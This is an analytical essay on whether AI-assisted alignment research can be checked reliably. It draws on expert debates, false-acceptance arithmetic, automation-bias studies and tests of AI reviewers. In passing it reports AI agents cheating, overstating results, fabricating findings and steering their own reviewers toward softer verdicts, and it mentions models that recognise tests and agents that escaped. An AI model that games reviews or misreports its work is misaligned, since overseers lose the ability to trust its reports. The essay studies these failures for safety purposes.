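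This method could improve alignment research a lot, and a tool could easily play the critic. But as another commenter pointed out, confirming flaws never establishes that none are left, and developers who want to build an agent need to know that their method has no fatal flaws. When the critic runs out of objections, they are in the same position as the researcher in the last section who had a draft revised until it was convincing. If the system doesn't exist yet, they also can't check its safety by attacking it, as a hacker could.

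In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced much of his wider disagreement with Christiano about AI to Christiano's belief that solutions are generally easy to verify. Wentworth's opposing claim, made more precise in the discussion of that post, is that people cannot safely hand over the work to an AI system if even one property their survival depends on is hard to verify. A plausible example is the system's honesty in situations that nobody can stage. Some properties are harder to verify than others, and indirect evidence might be good enough, but the argument explains why a long list of easily checked properties is not very reassuring.

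### Training a tool to be right when nobody can tell

Yudkowsky's version of the objection starts earlier, with how anyone would train a good alignment researcher. *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of dangers he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the renamed charity that Karnofsky had criticised), asserts that the field has no "recognition function" for telling real progress from noise, so a billion dollars of funding would produce mostly noise. The list also argues that people cannot work out the consequences of what an AI smarter than themselves proposes. That argument applies less to a tool of roughly human ability, but the complaint about recognising progress applies to any tool and to human researchers.

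Yudkowsky described the problem in a comment on Josh Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), a post about handing safety work over to AI. He imagined that in 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy believed, only out of social conformity, that human-level AI would arrive in 2050. The foundation wants an AI that would say so if this belief were groundless, but it can train the AI only on its own writings, and whenever it holds an essay contest on what it is getting wrong, the judges give the prize to somebody reassuring. Yudkowsky saw no way to use those judgements to train an AI with better views than the judges have. Machine learning can often train an AI to find answers that people can check, but here the judges can't check the answers.

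Clymer answered that developers should train an AI to imitate how people improve their opinions, rather than to repeat the opinions people hold now. They could check whether it changes its mind in response to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do. If it does, and if it isn't deceiving them, they could let it think for much longer than any person could and expect its conclusions to be about as good as those people would have reached with that much time. Clymer expected most of the AI's ability to come from training on tasks that are easy to check, followed by a final round of training on tasks that are not. Wentworth asked why good performance on the easy-to-check tasks should carry over to the others, and Clymer agreed that they disagreed mostly about that final step.

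I would put the difference this way: Clymer asks people to judge ways of reasoning, and Yudkowsky's example asks them to judge conclusions.

 

Good reasoning may well be easier to recognise than a correct conclusion. But judges who reward reassuring essays would probably also find reassuring reasoning more sensible.

A discussion of Leike's alignment MVP under the link post *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) illustrated the problem with invented numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look to a reviewer like promising alignment proposals, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A system that picks at random among the promising-looking documents will practically never pick a correct one. Selecting harder for a promising appearance can't fix this, so something else has to steer the system towards correct proposals.

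Christiano objected that this kind of counting would apply just as well to human authors, and thought it only partly true of them. If reviewers have only a few minutes, fooling them is the easier way to pass. If they have a long time and well-informed critics to help them, Christiano expected that doing good work would soon become easier than faking it. A commenter replied that the number of persuasive documents might fall from 2³⁰⁰ during training to 2²⁰⁰ after an expert has thought for a month and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years, which would still leave far more wrong documents than correct ones. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if Christiano is right about long evaluations, a tool period is valuable because it gives reviewers months to spend on a proposal instead of days. They lose this advantage if the tools lead to ten times as many proposals to review.

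### Three kinds of alignment work

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it, but both sides sometimes write as if all alignment research were equally hard to check.

In "number go up" work, a clear measurement shows whether things have improved. Lowering the rate of false reports in the honesty example qualifies, because anyone can rerun the test and see whether the rate has fallen.

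Most of empirical science is less clear-cut. Scientists also ask whether an experiment was a good one, what its results mean, and what else should be true if that interpretation is right. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of answering such questions, thanks to experiments and formal methods such as mathematics. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic, where researchers worried that models might behave well in tests partly because they recognised the tests. The researchers found and removed a set of training data that caused much of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.5. The final model was much less aware of being tested and much less misaligned. That is some evidence against the worry, since a model that behaves well because it recognises tests should behave worse when it stops recognising them.

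Conceptual research is work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements last much longer than in the empirical sciences. In alignment, one example is Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its overall approach to the safety of very capable AI. Experts can discuss whether the plan covers the right dangers, but they can't run it to find out.

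Whether research is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on whether it can be tested before anyone has to rely on it, so the same idea can change category over time. In 2018, the proposal to make AI safe by having two systems debate in front of a human judge was conceptual, but today's models are good enough for researchers to test parts of it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because it made predictions that people could test.

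Researchers often distinguish more simply between fuzzy tasks and "crisp" ones, which have a clear criterion for success. A project usually contains both. In the honesty example, measuring the fall from 29% to 1% is crisp. Working out why the rate fell is ordinary science. Deciding whether the model will be honest when no one can check is conceptual, at least for now.

Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that other fields also need to evaluate AI's work. Companies that want AI to do biology or design products need to know when its work is good, so they have a strong incentive to develop better checks, and many of these should help with alignment. But mistakes in other fields may matter less, and conceptual alignment research could remain harder to check than most of what companies want to sell.

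### Judging the work and judging where it came from

People can decide whether to trust a result by examining the result itself, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or by examining the process that produced it. For example, most readers of a string theory textbook trust it because professors wrote it, without checking the equations.

People may rely on this sort of trust more than they realise when they judge each other's research. They usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to get the right answer and not just to please them. They have less evidence of that with an AI, so Carlsmith accepts that people who can recognise good human research might still struggle to recognise equally good research by an AI. Wentworth made a similar point in the 2022 discussion. Researchers know how they arrived at their own ideas, and can sometimes show others. An AI may think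 so differently from people that faking a chain of thought they can follow would be easier than actually reasoning that way.

People can study an AI's process by testing it on questions they know the answers to and working out how the results carry over to questions they don't, or by examining its internal workings. Both methods might reveal flattery or lack of effort, but they are less likely to reveal an honest mistake. So evidence about a tool's process has to show that the tool is reliable on the type of question being asked, not just that it is honest.

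People can use AI assistance to judge outputs. These methods, known as scalable oversight, include splitting a hard judgement into smaller ones and having AI systems argue each side. Carlsmith doubts that they are always enough. For example, a huge team of average online workers could probably not evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. But the plan only requires people to evaluate alignment research about as good as that of the best human experts, which should be substantially easier than evaluating the work of a superintelligence.

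Carlsmith therefore proposes that AI first automate empirical alignment research, which people can check best because experiments expose many of the mistakes. People would then use the abundant AI labour to improve their checking methods. They could compare hundreds of forms of AI assistance, study how models behave outside the situations they were trained in, and get much better at reading models' internal workings. Finally, they would apply the improved methods to conceptual research.

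This seems the most promising answer to the pessimists, because it doesn't assume that people can already judge conceptual work. The difficult step is showing that a method of checking such work is reliable. To test a method, researchers need cases where they know the right answer, and philosophy and futurism have few. They can test it in other fields, but they then have to judge whether the results carry over. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the first trustworthy AI researcher won't take major untestable conceptual advances. Even then, somebody would have to put together the varied evidence that the AI is safe, which Carlsmith counts as partly conceptual work.

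The proposal would suit a period of tool AI, because a tool can suggest experiments for people to run and help interpret the results. The work would be slower than with agents, so people might have to run fewer experiments.

### How many accepted results would be wrong

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the checks. Let *p* be the share of results that are sound, *s* the share of sound results that reviewers accept, and *f* the false acceptance rate, the share of unsound results that they accept. Then

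wrong share of accepted results = (1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *ps*)

The top line counts the unsound results that get through, and the bottom line counts everything that gets through. (The last section's formula for drafts was a special case in which the researcher accepts everything sound. There, *s* stood for what is *p* here.)

Suppose that 20% of results are sound and reviewers accept 90% of those. If they also accept 10% of the unsound results, 31% of what they accept is unsound. If they accept 30% of the unsound results, that rises to 57%. On a harder problem, where only 2% of results are sound, 84% of what they accept is unsound even if they accept only 10% of the unsound results. These inputs are made up, and nobody knows the true ones for conceptual alignment research.

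Generating results faster doesn't help on its own, because the number of results doesn't appear in the formula. The table shows the effect of a tool that increases output from 100 papers to 1,000.

| Situation | Papers | Sound papers accepted | Unsound papers accepted | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool (*p* = 0.2, *s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1) | 100 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Ten times the output, equally good checks | 1,000 | 180 | 80 | 31% |
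| Ten times the output, hurried checks (*f* = 0.3) | 1,000 | 180 | 240 | 57% |
| Ten times the output, harder problem (*p* = 0.02) | 1,000 | 18 | 98 | 84% |
| Ten times the output, stricter checks (*s* = 0.3, *f* = 0.01) | 1,000 | 60 | 8 | 12% |

If the checks stay equally good, the field gains 162 sound papers and 72 unsound ones, and a reader of an accepted paper is as likely to be misled as before. Keeping the checks that good would take ten times as much reviewing. If the same reviewers handle all the papers, they will have a tenth of the time for each, and more errors will probably get through.

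The bottom row shows how speed could help. Reviewers there are so strict that they reject 70% of the sound papers, but they also reject 99% of the unsound ones. Losing that many sound papers is acceptable when more can be produced quickly. Leike made the same point in the 2022 discussion, arguing that avoiding bad proposals matters much more than accepting every good one, since more computing power can make up for the good ones people miss. Leike doubted that unaided people could avoid accepting bad proposals, but was fairly optimistic about people with AI assistance.

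But stricter review helps only if it cuts the acceptance rate for unsound work by a larger factor than the rate for sound work. If reviewers become ten times less likely to accept any paper, sound or unsound, then *s* and *f* both fall tenfold and the wrong share stays the same. Suppose *s* is 0.9 and no more than 5% of accepted results may be wrong. By the formula, reviewers could then accept at most about 1.2% of unsound results if 20% of all results were sound, and about 0.1% if only 2% were sound.

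### Whether breakthroughs in other sciences would show that the tools are competent

One commenter on Wentworth's story of the company that accepts slop suggested that the company would also test its AI on problems that are easy to verify. The commenter thought that elegant solutions to old puzzles in physics and biology would be a reason to trust the same AI's alignment research.

Wentworth expected that the AI would make real breakthroughs in those fields and still produce slop in alignment. Problems that are hard to check differ systematically from those that are easy to check, so good performance on one kind might not carry over to the other. Training on human approval could make the difference larger, because it rewards answers that appeal to evaluators' biases.

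Events in 2026 fit this fairly well. AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and a computer could check many of the proofs. Nobody can point to an equally clear success in conceptual alignment research. However, this doesn't prove that AI is worse at conceptual work. Even if it were equally good at everything, people would see its successes mostly in fields where they can recognise them.

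These breakthroughs are also weak evidence of how often the same system is wrong. Suppose that a tool gets one attempt in 100 right. In mathematics, a proof checker rejects the 99 failures, so people see only the correct proof. Now suppose that the tool did equally well on a conceptual alignment problem, and that reviewers accepted 90% of sound results and 10% of unsound ones. Of the results they accepted, 92% would be wrong.

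The breakthroughs are still relevant to alignment research, a good deal of which involves mathematics or code, because they show that AI can reason through very long and difficult arguments. A system that finds errors in proofs may also be good at finding gaps in informal arguments. People therefore have reason to expect more sound results than before, and perhaps better AI critics, but no reason to check the research less.

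### Leike's view in 2026, and replies to it

By January 2026 Leike was working at Anthropic and was more optimistic than ever. *Alignment is not solved* says that alignment increasingly looks solvable. Its main evidence comes from automated auditing, in which one AI tries to get a model to misbehave in invented scenarios and another judges the result. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025, and simple changes to training reduced one worrying kind of misbehaviour to almost zero.

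Leike stressed that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. Once they can't, improving a model will feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Leike considers that problem unsolved, but would still leave it to a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability. People should be able to understand that researcher's work, because it would be in their own field.

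Leike writes in the essay that his team worked on fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 without making much progress, and didn't really know why. He doubts that this will prevent automation, for three reasons. Researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment. Models could also try many ideas, including uninteresting ones, and people could then pick out the best findings and have the models replicate them many times. Finally, decisions that require research taste take up only a small fraction of the team's time.

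Even if that last point is true, it may not be very reassuring. In the honesty example, the coding and testing could take weeks, whereas the inference from 1% to "this model is honest" takes a sentence. A commenter made the related argument that all research involves fuzzy judgements, even in the parts that look crisp. Someone who writes code for an experiment decides how to structure it, what to plot and which patterns to mention. Nobody can separate all these decisions and check them, and similar models may get them wrong in similar ways. Leike replied that most such decisions don't matter much and that people would still evaluate the important results, but agreed that poor performance on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weaknesses.

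The measurements may also not capture what matters. Leike relies on one called performance gap recovered, which measures how far a method brings a model trained by a weak supervisor towards the performance it would reach if trained on correct answers. Researchers can calculate it only where they have the correct answers. They then need to judge whether the method will work where they don't, and nobody has learned how to measure that.

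Others at Anthropic were less encouraged by the same progress. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger agreed that most current language models are pretty well aligned, so the disagreement is mainly about what this implies for later systems. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes Leike's own warning that a solvable problem is not the same as a solved one. It also reports Greenblatt's estimate that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, given the political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety. The escapes by AI agents that Bengio described in September happened months after Leike's essay. They are a reason not to rely heavily on good audit results, though they don't refute Leike, who was writing mainly about Anthropic's models and called the auditing very imperfect.

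Leike's most important claim for a period of tool AI is that people will be able to understand the work of a human-level AI researcher. They will probably be able to follow its papers, but the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment could follow the arguments they read and were still often fooled. Alignment researchers with months to check the work should do better.

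## How well human and AI reviewers catch the errors

Results from freelancers who had three minutes per answer are a poor guide to how well alignment researchers would catch errors if they had months. Better comparisons come from studies that gave faulty advice to experienced doctors, sent AI-written papers to conference reviewers, or ran AI reviewers on papers that people had already rejected. None of these studies tested reviewers on conceptual alignment research, where the false acceptance rate is still unknown, but they give some idea of how often review fails and why.

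### Why people accept a machine's answer

People tend to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields. Wrong advice from a medical decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Workload, task complexity and time pressure all affected how much people relied on the machine, presumably because they leave less attention for checking its advice.

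Computer advice that is sometimes wrong can still improve people's decisions. In *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012), 26 family doctors prescribed for 20 invented patients, saw a computer's advice, and could then change their answers. The advice was right 70% of the time. After seeing it, the doctors corrected a wrong answer in 13.1% of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%. The share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%.

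If the doctors started out right equally often whether the advice was good or bad, these figures imply roughly that good advice moved them off a wrong answer 38% of the time, and bad advice moved them off a right answer 34% of the time. They could barely tell good advice from bad, and the advice helped because most of it was good. At the same rates of switching, it would have done net harm if less than about 48% of it had been good. A tool working on a hard alignment problem may well be right less often than that.

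Language models have a similar effect, even on people trained to evaluate them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors took a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They then diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o if they wanted. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

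The doctors with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of their cases contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. Some of the drop may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice, because the comparison group had correct recommendations.

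Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

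Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* found that time pressure and incentives changed how well people did overall, but a faulty AI lowered accuracy under every condition. In one of the experiments, with 359 participants, people who consulted the AI followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Reviewers who accepted wrong answers at that rate would miss most of an AI's errors. People who trusted AI more, or who enjoyed thinking less, were more likely to follow it.

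Alignment reviewers have some advantages over these participants. They get an argument as well as an answer, can rerun experiments, and can take time before deciding. However, alignment research is complicated to check, and Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias mainly in tasks where checking the answer was complicated. Rejecting a result also takes work, because the reviewer has to find the fault and defend the objection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

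A more accurate tool may make reviewers worse at catching its errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* explains that people rely more on a more accurate system and so are less able to notice when it fails. Some people look at the information that shows an error and still don't see it. The same article reports that training, reminders to verify and practice with faulty systems had achieved little. Goddard and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful about making users accountable for their decisions, showing how confident the system is, and having it provide information instead of a recommendation. A researcher could easily try the last of these by asking a tool what evidence bears on whether a method makes models honest, and forming an opinion before asking for the tool's.

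### More papers and less time for each

Reviewers often don't choose how long they spend on a paper. Submissions to AI conferences have grown exponentially, and if they grow faster than the number of reviewers, each paper gets less attention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add that this growth has made it harder to find the right reviewers. Conferences rely on automated matching, so some reviews come from people who are inexperienced or don't know the subject. This problem predates AI-written papers, and Kirgis and colleagues expect AI-generated submissions to make it worse.

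AI has also made writing a paper much cheaper than reviewing one. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had AI agents produce 117 computer-science papers for about $9 each. Reviewing a paper used to take about 1% as much time as writing it, by Leike's estimate, but when a paper costs $9 to write, reviewing accounts for nearly all of the combined cost.

Some reviewers appear to have had AI write their reviews. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an analysis of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text, flagged 21% of them as entirely AI-generated. Detection software makes mistakes, but even if only half of the flagged reviews were AI-generated, that would be about 8,000 reviews.

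Bowkis and colleagues expect the same pressure in automated alignment research. But unlike a conference, a developer in a period of tool AI controls how much work the tools produce as well as how much its staff review. It could cap the number of AI-drafted results per reviewer. Little would be lost if nobody would have checked the extra results properly anyway.

### When the reviewers know the question well

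In some recent work, experts had no trouble rejecting AI research. Kirgis and colleagues worked with the researchers who wrote two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model receives data unlike the data it was built for.

Kirgis and colleagues gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for AI usage, and computing power for experiments. It could use the web, but the answer wasn't there because the original authors hadn't published it. One or two of those authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a top conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

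On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got 2 ("Reject") and the other paper got 1 ("Strong Reject"). The agents did all the engineering without help, and the authors found the agents' literature reviews impressive and their first hypotheses reasonable. But the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. In the other paper, the agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data from a model's internal workings. When these failed, it concluded that no such method could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

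Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring faults:

- The agents had poor judgement about what counts as publishable research.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.
- They didn't go back and start again when an approach failed.
- They misjudged their time and money, and left more than half of the AI budget unspent.
- They gradually stopped following instructions.

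A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, although it burned through its budget in two days.

With tool AI, a person would choose the experiments and manage the budget, so several of these faults would matter less. The tool could still write a paragraph claiming, on the basis of a few failed attempts, that something is impossible in general, and a person would have to notice the error.

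Nguyen had spent months on the same question and reached a different answer, and so was unusually well placed to notice. Someone reviewing a new proposal for aligning a superhuman system has no answer of their own to compare it with. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter. Both papers were plainly bad, so the study shows little about how experts would handle a paper that was wrong but convincing. The study covers only two questions, and the core team says in its newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that its well-known doubts about explosive AI progress could have influenced the work.

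Ordinary peer reviewers know much less about the question. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line, and about half of the papers it accepts would be rejected if the process were run again. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. GPT-4 did better. (Planted flaws are a useful way of measuring review more generally, and a later section covers them.)

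### The AI paper that passed peer review

An AI-written paper has passed ordinary peer review. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and several universities that generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which ones.

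One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, and the other two scored below it. The team withdrew the highest-scoring paper, as it had planned in advance, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three typical submissions each had an independent 70% chance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time, so one success in three is not impressive. People had also picked the most promising ideas and outputs at each stage, though they didn't edit the papers. The team's own reviewers thought one of the three was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the main conference.

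The paper's acceptance also isn't an example of reviewers accepting something false. The paper reported a negative result, which was the workshop's theme, and the reviewers' scores don't show whether it was sound. The acceptance does show that reviewers don't reliably reject AI-written work for looking AI-written. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones that got in, though Lu and colleagues reported all three of their submissions.

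### A blind test for safety researchers

Testing alignment researchers would be the most direct way to find out how well they review AI work. The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give AI safety researchers faulty outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them, and see whether they catch the flaws. Researchers who miss fairly simple flaws would probably miss harder ones too, even if no AI was scheming.

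The author now thinks that the research agenda "mostly doesn't work in its current form", for various reasons that the post doesn't give, but still thinks something similar might work. The author says that in the closest existing study, several teams examined a model that other researchers had tampered with.

Experimenters have to know what the flaws are in any such test, so it can measure how often researchers miss errors that somebody already understands, but not how often the whole field would miss an error. It would be a strong warning if researchers missed simple flaws, but only mildly reassuring if they caught them. The results still seem worth knowing, and a developer that intends to rely on its researchers' judgement could run a small version on its own staff before the stakes are high.

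### How often AI reviewers accept weak papers

If people don't have time to review everything, AI could do some of the reviewing. Several teams have tested this by giving old conference papers to AI reviewers and comparing the AI's decisions with the conference's.

Lu and colleagues built a reviewer that combines five AI reviews into one decision. On papers from 2025, after its training data ended, it accepted 83% of the papers ICLR accepted and 52% of those it rejected. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool that reads only the manuscript. It accepted 76% of accepted papers and 52% of rejected ones. For comparison, when two human committees at NeurIPS 2021 reviewed the same papers, one accepted 48% of the papers the other accepted and 17% of those the other rejected.

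The last column below shows the result of applying the formula from section 3 to these rates, assuming that 20% of papers are good. For a reviewer who accepted everything, the result would be 80%.

| Reviewer | Good papers accepted | Bad papers accepted | Bad share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 48% | 17% | 59% |
| AI Scientist's reviewer | 83% | 52% | 71% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 76% | 52% | 73% |
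| Human committee and AI Scientist's reviewer both accept | 40% | 9% | 47% |

"Good" here means only that a conference accepted the paper. Conferences reject sound papers for being dull and accept unsound ones by mistake, so these aren't real false acceptance rates, and the numbers for alignment research could be quite different. The two AI reviewers seem too generous, but a higher threshold might fix that. Lu and colleagues' reviewer did as well as the human committee on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on good and bad papers, at 66%.

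The bottom row assumes that people and AI make their mistakes independently. If both tend to miss errors in the same papers, adding a second reviewer helps much less. AI reviewers may well share some human blind spots because they learned from human reviews, and they may share others with the AI that wrote the paper.

Average scores can hide these problems. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that GPT-5's scores differed from a human expert's by 0.91 points on average at Agents4Science, a conference for AI-written papers. But the experts saw only the 79 papers that the AI reviewers had rated highly, so the comparison can't show whether the AI reviewers rejected good papers. It also can't show whether the AI reviewers and the experts noticed the same faults.

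### What AI reviewers can see

AI reviewers do better with access to the underlying work. The Stanford tool gave an average score of 5.45 out of 10 to the papers that Claude Code wrote for Zhang and colleagues, which is between its averages for rejected and accepted human-written papers. It would have accepted about 23 of the 117 AI-written papers. The researchers inspected all of them and thought none was good enough for a top venue.

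The researchers then had AI reviewers look at the code and logs as well as the manuscript. Average scores fell by between 0.42 and 0.86 points, depending on which agent had written the papers. When the researchers checked the papers by hand, they found numbers or methods that didn't match the underlying files in 77% of Kimi Code's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 5% of Codex's. A reviewer who sees only the manuscript has almost no chance of finding such a mismatch.

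However, honest reporting didn't make the research good. Codex's papers seldom misreported anything, but 41% of them had too little evidence, for example because they used one small dataset when a proper test needs several. The AI reviewers also gave credit for honesty about negative results, which the researchers say human reviewers would not count as a strength. In the honesty example, a reviewer who checked the code and logs would be able to confirm the measured fall but not the conclusion drawn from it.

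The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also used AI reviewers, which did rather well. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in more than a dozen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Other AI systems helping with the projects made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught it each time.

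The reviewer still mostly gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts thought were hopeless. It also listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. A person given the same list would have to work out which objections mattered.

Kirgis and colleagues also can't tell how good the reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. A proper test would include good papers too. One of the outside AI reviewers recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports as important context. People might also cite a favorable review if they could choose among several AI reviewers.

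### AI reviewers that believe the write-up

In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reports that AI gave reasonable reviews of fairly simple work when told to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions. On harder work, AI reviewers sometimes believed write-ups in which other AI systems claimed results they hadn't achieved. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Reviewers missed cheating much more often without such an instruction.

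Greenblatt also found that a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to progress. Runs that cheated and overstated their results looked better even though they achieved less. When a reviewer pointed out missing work, the AI would sometimes call it a documented limitation or defer it to future work, and reviewers often accepted the excuse.

Some review failures depend on the AI being an agent. For example, agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. With a tool, a person would write those instructions. But a misleading write-up is text, so it can fool a reviewer no matter who requested the review.

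*BadScientist* (2025) tested AI reviewers on papers with fabricated results, which an AI had written to be as attractive as possible. The reviewers accepted many of them. Often a reviewer noted a concern about a paper's integrity and recommended acceptance anyway. Asking reviewers to be more careful was not enough, and most attempts to have them detect fabrication did only slightly better than guessing. An honest tool would not fabricate results on purpose, but reviewers who note a serious concern and then ignore it would do just as much harm when the errors are honest mistakes. Developers could partly guard against this by having a person read every serious concern, whatever the reviewer recommends.

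### Critique, debate and splitting up a claim

An AI review is a simple case of scalable oversight. Scalable oversight methods aim to give people an easier question than whether the work is right. We can use the honesty example to show how three of them work, starting from the tool's claim that a new training method makes models honest.

In critique, a second AI looks for faults in the claim. It might point out that every test task involved code, so the model may only have learned to recognise impossible code. A reviewer who hadn't thought of this could read the list of tasks and confirm in minutes that they all involved code. Critique fails if the AI doesn't find the important fault, or if it lists that fault 14th out of 30 and the reviewer overlooks it.

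In debate, two AI systems argue for and against the claim in front of a human judge. The critic says that the method works only on code. The defender answers that false reports also fell on impossible maths problems. The critic replies that the model may have recognised those as tests too. The judge now has to decide only whether the model can recognise the tests, which somebody may be able to check with an experiment. The hope is that a false claim always depends on some weak point, and that the critic can lead the judge to it. However, the better debater may win without being right.

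The third method is to split the claim into questions and answer each one:

- Did the rate of false reports really fall?
- Could the model have learned the answers to the test?
- Does it also admit failure on tasks that have nothing to do with code?
- How much do all these tests reveal about honesty in situations that nobody can stage?

Anyone with the files can answer the first question, and experiments can help a lot with the second and third. The last needs judgement.

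Bowkis and colleagues' main objection is that most existing methods assume a person can give a clear and correct answer to each part of a task, but some parts will be hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Their example is judging how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether the next model will scheme. If the judge gets this wrong, any safety assessment that relies on the experiment could also be wrong. They think it is unclear whether debate and similar methods would work on such tasks. Combining the answers is a separate difficulty, because their errors may be related.

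Bowkis and colleagues also suggest simpler improvements, such as choosing and training judges carefully, having the AI point out its most important decisions, and having experts give opinions in structured rounds. These seem sensible and easy to adopt, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt they would be enough, because human judgement has limits that no procedure removes.

Splitting up a claim still helps if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this is true in alignment. In the honesty example, people can judge the first three questions more reliably than the original claim, but the fourth is almost as hard as the claim itself. A reviewer who has just answered three questions well may be overconfident about the fourth.

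## What happened when AI systems worked on measurable alignment problems

Human reviewers matter less when a computer can score the result. Most alignment research can't be scored this way, but some problems are outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can measure success against a known answer. (Carlsmith would call this "number go up" work.) In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which AI systems worked on such problems. They are the best direct evidence so far of what AI can contribute to alignment research, and of which errors remain when results are checked with a metric. Both studies used agents, which spent days thinking of methods, running experiments and revising their ideas with little human involvement, whereas a tool would only think of methods.

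### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

The first study worked on a problem described in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). People may one day have to train AI systems whose work they can't reliably judge. The paper proposed studying this with a small model in place of the people. The small model, called the weak teacher, labels a set of examples and makes some mistakes. A larger model, the student, then trains on those labels. The student might copy the mistakes. But if it already knows how to do the task from its earlier training, even faulty labels could be enough to bring out that knowledge.

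They scored the outcome with performance gap recovered (PGR), the measure that Leike later relied on:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student model reaches if it trains on correct answers instead of the teacher's labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student gets 65% after training on the teacher's labels. The student has recovered 5 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

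In Burns and colleagues' experiments, a model of roughly GPT-2's ability taught GPT-4 language tasks. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its teacher's performance and the performance it reaches when trained on correct labels. Student models recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

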